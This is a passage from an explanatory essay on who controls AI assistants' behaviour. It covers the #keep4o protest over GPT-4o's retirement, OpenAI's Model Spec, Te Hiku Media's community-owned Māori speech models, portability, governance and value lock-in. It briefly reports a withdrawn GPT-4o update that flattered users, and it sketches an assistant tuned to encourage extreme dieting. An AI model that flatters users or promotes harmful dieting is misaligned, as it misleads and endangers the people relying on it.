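Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts from those first days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. Many users felt that their companion existed only in that model, so taking it to another provider made no sense to them. Lai argues that they could therefore only protest. Among posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 28% used the language of rights, compared with 15% of other posts.

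In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) followed the movement until March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts. Only 2.3% of the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o. In 12,748 posts, users asked OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them, while 976 posts asked for long-term preservation or independent use, for example through open weights.

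These figures fit Lai's account, but both studies searched for a hashtag about keeping GPT-4o, which someone who had quietly moved to another chatbot had little reason to use. Wu also used an AI model to classify the posts and hasn't finished checking its classifications. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports on users who tried to leave without giving up the model's character.

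The protesters won more time and some influence. OpenAI (2026) said their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which gave users more control over the assistant's warmth and tone. But it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about six months after restoring it, with two weeks' notice. The *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the retirement a "calculated breach of trust". OpenAI also removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, less than a month later, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

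Even during those six months, users didn't fully get the old model back. Wu reports that from September 2025 ChatGPT could switch to a different model in the middle of a sensitive conversation, regardless of which model the user had chosen.

OpenAI justified retiring GPT-4o by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure partly reflects who had access, since OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). In a service as large as ChatGPT, 0.1% is also probably hundreds of thousands of people. Still, the small share helps explain why their protest had limited effect, since OpenAI could lose all of them and keep nearly all its users.

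### OpenAI's Model Spec and public input

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company wants AI that people can "help shape". But the Model Spec gives communities limited power. Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* explains that in the 2025 version, OpenAI's rules come first, then developers' instructions, then users' requests. A forum that builds an assistant on OpenAI's model counts as a developer, so its rules take priority over members' requests but not over OpenAI's rules. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, worries that whoever controls the top level could direct such a system towards any goal.

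On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation. Models should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of what people value, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. OpenAI also dropped much of its detailed style guidance because it thinks more capable models need to use judgment in situations that instructions don't cover.

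The revision could help the forum, since its rulebook consists of instructions. But it could also change the assistant's manner in situations the rulebook doesn't cover.

OpenAI has run pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. In August 2025 it called its models' defaults "powerful" and asked for more public input on them. OpenAI still decides what to do with the answers. It also consults people as individuals, so a rule that a forum spent months agreeing on may count for no more than one person's opinion. *Collective Constitutional AI* went further by training a model on rules the public had voted on, though the researchers still filtered the statements.

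OpenAI has placed the Model Spec's text in the public domain, so a community can copy any part of it into its own rulebook, but not the training that taught OpenAI's models to follow it.

### A community that built its own models

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, avoided much of this problem by building its own speech models. According to RNZ, it is a charity that belongs collectively to five iwi, or tribes, in the country's Far North. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* reports that Te Hiku's archive includes about 1,000 hours of recordings of Māori speakers. Te Hiku trains its models only on material that people have agreed to contribute, and the contributors still own it.

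Te Hiku's speech recogniser is 92% accurate for Māori and 82% for speech that mixes languages, according to *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech’s Values* (2026), Telkom University's repost of an IEEE Spectrum article. No outside provider can retire this model or change its defaults.

Te Hiku Media restricts the use of its work. Its *Kaitiakitanga License*, named after the Māori concept of guardianship, argues that many Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from public tools and data, so simply opening access would expose them to a new, digital form of colonization. Under the licence, Te Hiku remains the guardian of the data people share with it, and users can't use its tools for purposes such as surveillance. The ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology, reports that the licence also covers Te Hiku's partnerships with outside organizations.

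This independence has relied on public money. Scoop reported that the government awarded NZ$13 million to Papa Reo, Te Hiku's language technology project. The seven-year funding began in 2020, so it should end in about 2027. Te Hiku also built its speech recogniser with software from the chip company NVIDIA, according to Lee's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*.

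Hosting can be temporary, as another Māori project shows. A researcher named Keegan developed a synthetic voice and wants the speaker's three tribes, rather than a university, to be its guardians. The company Catalyst IT donated the hosting and computing power, but only for a year.

The patients' forum would find it harder to copy Te Hiku's approach, because advising patients is a broader task than recognising speech and involves more value judgments. Small communities may do better by sharing the work. The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak* says that Papa Reo aims to let smaller Indigenous communities build their own language tools while keeping control of their data.

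### Should leaving be easy?

Portability could give communities more bargaining power, as in the $8,000 example. But a threat to leave works only if losing the customer would matter to the provider, and one patients' forum brings in little money. Several forums would have more leverage if they negotiated together, each with its files ready to move.

Portability could also keep AI systems' values more varied. If communities can take their norms to several providers, no single company's defaults determine how every assistant talks about illness or religion. The variety may be limited, because most communities would still choose from the same few base models, whose values can survive a good deal of further training. Still, a community that can choose among three base models has more control than one tied to a single model.

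Some people also need continuity because they have built routines around an assistant. Wu argues that a newer version isn't necessarily an adequate replacement for these users. But some of the old behaviour may be worth losing. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who considers it a safety concern when users become so attached to a model that they oppose its retirement.

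Harmful tuning can move between providers too. For example, a group could tune an assistant to encourage extreme dieting, lose its account, and take the same preference pairs to a less careful provider. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. But making it hard for every community to leave is a poor way to stop a few dangerous ones, because a determined group would keep its own copy of the preference pairs and could train an open-weight model on them. The new provider can also run its own safety tests before it hosts the tuned model.

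Safety fixes are a harder problem. A provider that finds a fault in a hosted model can correct it for everyone at once, but it can't correct copies on hundreds of other servers. Central control can also spread faults just as quickly, as it did when an OpenAI update made ChatGPT flatter users. Communities with their own copies could follow the developer's safety notices and rerun their tests after each one. Some volunteers wouldn't keep up, so unfixed faults would still be a concern for a health forum.

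Finally, every move may give another company a copy of members' private questions. The community can reduce this risk by sending only edited records and having the old provider erase its copy, but this doesn't undo what the old provider has already learned from the data.

The case for portability therefore seems strongest for records that a community made itself, such as its rulebook, comparisons and tests. They are easy to move, and the new provider still has to train and test a model before anyone uses it. Moving a complete tuned model saves more work but carries over any faults in it.

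### What open weights solve

A community that runs an open-weight model on its own server can keep the same defaults for as long as it likes, but it has to pay for the server. If a suitable graphics card rents for $2 an hour, running it all month costs about $1,460, more than twice the $570 a month that the forum would spend on forced rebuilds with a closed provider. The forum would no longer pay the provider's usage fees, so which option is cheaper depends on how much members use the assistant.

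A model that never changes also becomes outdated. It will lack information about drugs approved after its training, though the forum can add a new drug's leaflet to the prompt. Newer models will reason better, so the forum will probably want a newer base model eventually. It will then have to rebuild and test its tuning, just as if a provider had retired the old model, but it can choose when to do this and keep the old assistant running until the new one is ready.

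Open weights don't remove the leanings a base model has from its pretraining, and they don't help people attached to a model whose weights remain closed. The #keep4o protesters couldn't download GPT-4o. According to Wu, OpenAI hadn't offered developers a fixed version of the later GPT-4o that ChatGPT users knew.

### Who speaks for the community

In many online communities, whoever has the administrator's password effectively decides whether to export the community's data. In the forum's case, that person could send members' health questions to a new company overnight, or block a move that most members want. The forum could prevent both by requiring a members' vote and giving at least two officers the ability to carry out the result.

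A member who opposes the move should also be able to take a copy of her questions, choices and reasons, and withdraw them before the new provider trains on them, because removing their influence from a model that has already learned from them is much harder.

Suppose the third of members who opposed the dose rule leave and start their own forum. Both groups can have copies of the rulebook and test questions. The comparisons are harder to share because they contain members' private questions, and members may not want a group they have left to keep them. If each forum keeps only its own members' comparisons, the new one starts with about 4,000 and the old one has about 8,000. The forum should agree on rules for dividing the comparisons before a dispute begins.

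A cooperative, a trust or a data-sovereignty arrangement would each handle these decisions differently. Members own a cooperative and usually have one vote each. In a trust, trustees manage the data and have a legal duty to act in the beneficiaries' interests.

Data sovereignty is based on a people's authority over information about itself. In *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge*, Hill (2026) reports technologist Amber Craig's view that people should steward data rather than own it. The Spinoff quotes a similar view, that information about a family or tribe is inherently collective. Te Hiku combines this idea with individual rights by letting contributors keep ownership of their data while it acts as guardian.

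The table describes how each arrangement might work, though the details would depend on its own rules.

| | Cooperative | Trust | Data sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves an export | Members or their elected board | Trustees | Guardians acting for the people concerned |
| What a dissenting member can do | Vote, stand for the board or leave | Challenge trustees who neglect their duty | Object through the community's own processes |
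| How it could handle a split | Members vote on who gets what | Trustees divide or share the data in both groups' interests | Guardians may keep the data together because it belongs to the whole people |
| Main weakness | A majority can override a minority | Members depend on a few people's judgment | It needs an authority that members already accept |

A cooperative probably suits the patients' forum best because the forum's members already vote on rules. The cooperative could add independent trustees for the most private records. Data sovereignty fits less well because the members share an illness but have no long-standing institutions like a tribe's. For Māori groups, Taiuru has proposed five further licences based on Te Hiku's, so each group wouldn't have to write its own from scratch.

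### Whether AI could fix a society's values

So far, lock-in has meant that a customer can't easily leave a provider. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) uses the word much more broadly, for a state in which one set of ideas or values becomes dominant and the alternatives fade or disappear. This could happen even if people changed chatbots every week, as long as all the chatbots encouraged similar views.

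Qiu and colleagues suspect a feedback loop. An AI model learns from what people write, people adopt some of what it tells them, and the next model learns from those people. The same opinion then gets counted repeatedly, as if each repetition were new evidence. In their mathematical model, a group of people and one AI system try to estimate an unknown quantity. The group fails to reach the truth if

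(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

where N − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each person's belief, and λ₂ is how much each person trusts the AI's. With 100 people and both trust levels at 0.05, the result is 0.25, and the group eventually finds the right answer. With both at 0.2, the result is 4, and the group becomes confident in a wrong one.

This shows how a loop could work, but the people in the model never talk to one another and never realise that the AI is repeating their own views. Many questions about values also have no agreed true answer.

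Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop with 100 AI agents that held different opinions and repeatedly consulted an AI authority, which formed its view by combining theirs. On all four topics tested, the agents' opinions ended up close together near one end of the scale. But the same small model, GPT-4.1 nano, played every agent and the authority, so the result may reflect that model's behavior more than people's.

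The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues measured how varied the moral, political and religious ideas were in people's messages in WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and OpenAI's models. Over time, variety fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in those to GPT-3.5. At each of the three model updates they could test, the trend shifted toward less variety. Among the most active 1% of users, variety also appeared to fall after updates on their main measure, but this could be chance (p = 0.07).

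The researchers call this early-stage evidence and acknowledge that something else may have caused the drops. What people ask about in their messages may also differ from what they believe. The study gives some reason to take the hypothesis seriously, but it doesn't establish that AI is locking in a society's values.

Portability wouldn't necessarily prevent this kind of lock-in. Qiu and colleagues warn that personalised models could replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. The forum could become an echo chamber if its assistant's answers shape what members expect and the next assistant learns from their judgments. Communities might still disagree with one another, which would preserve some variety across society. To reduce the risk within the forum, the organizers could ask newcomers, who have used the assistant least, to judge some of the comparisons.
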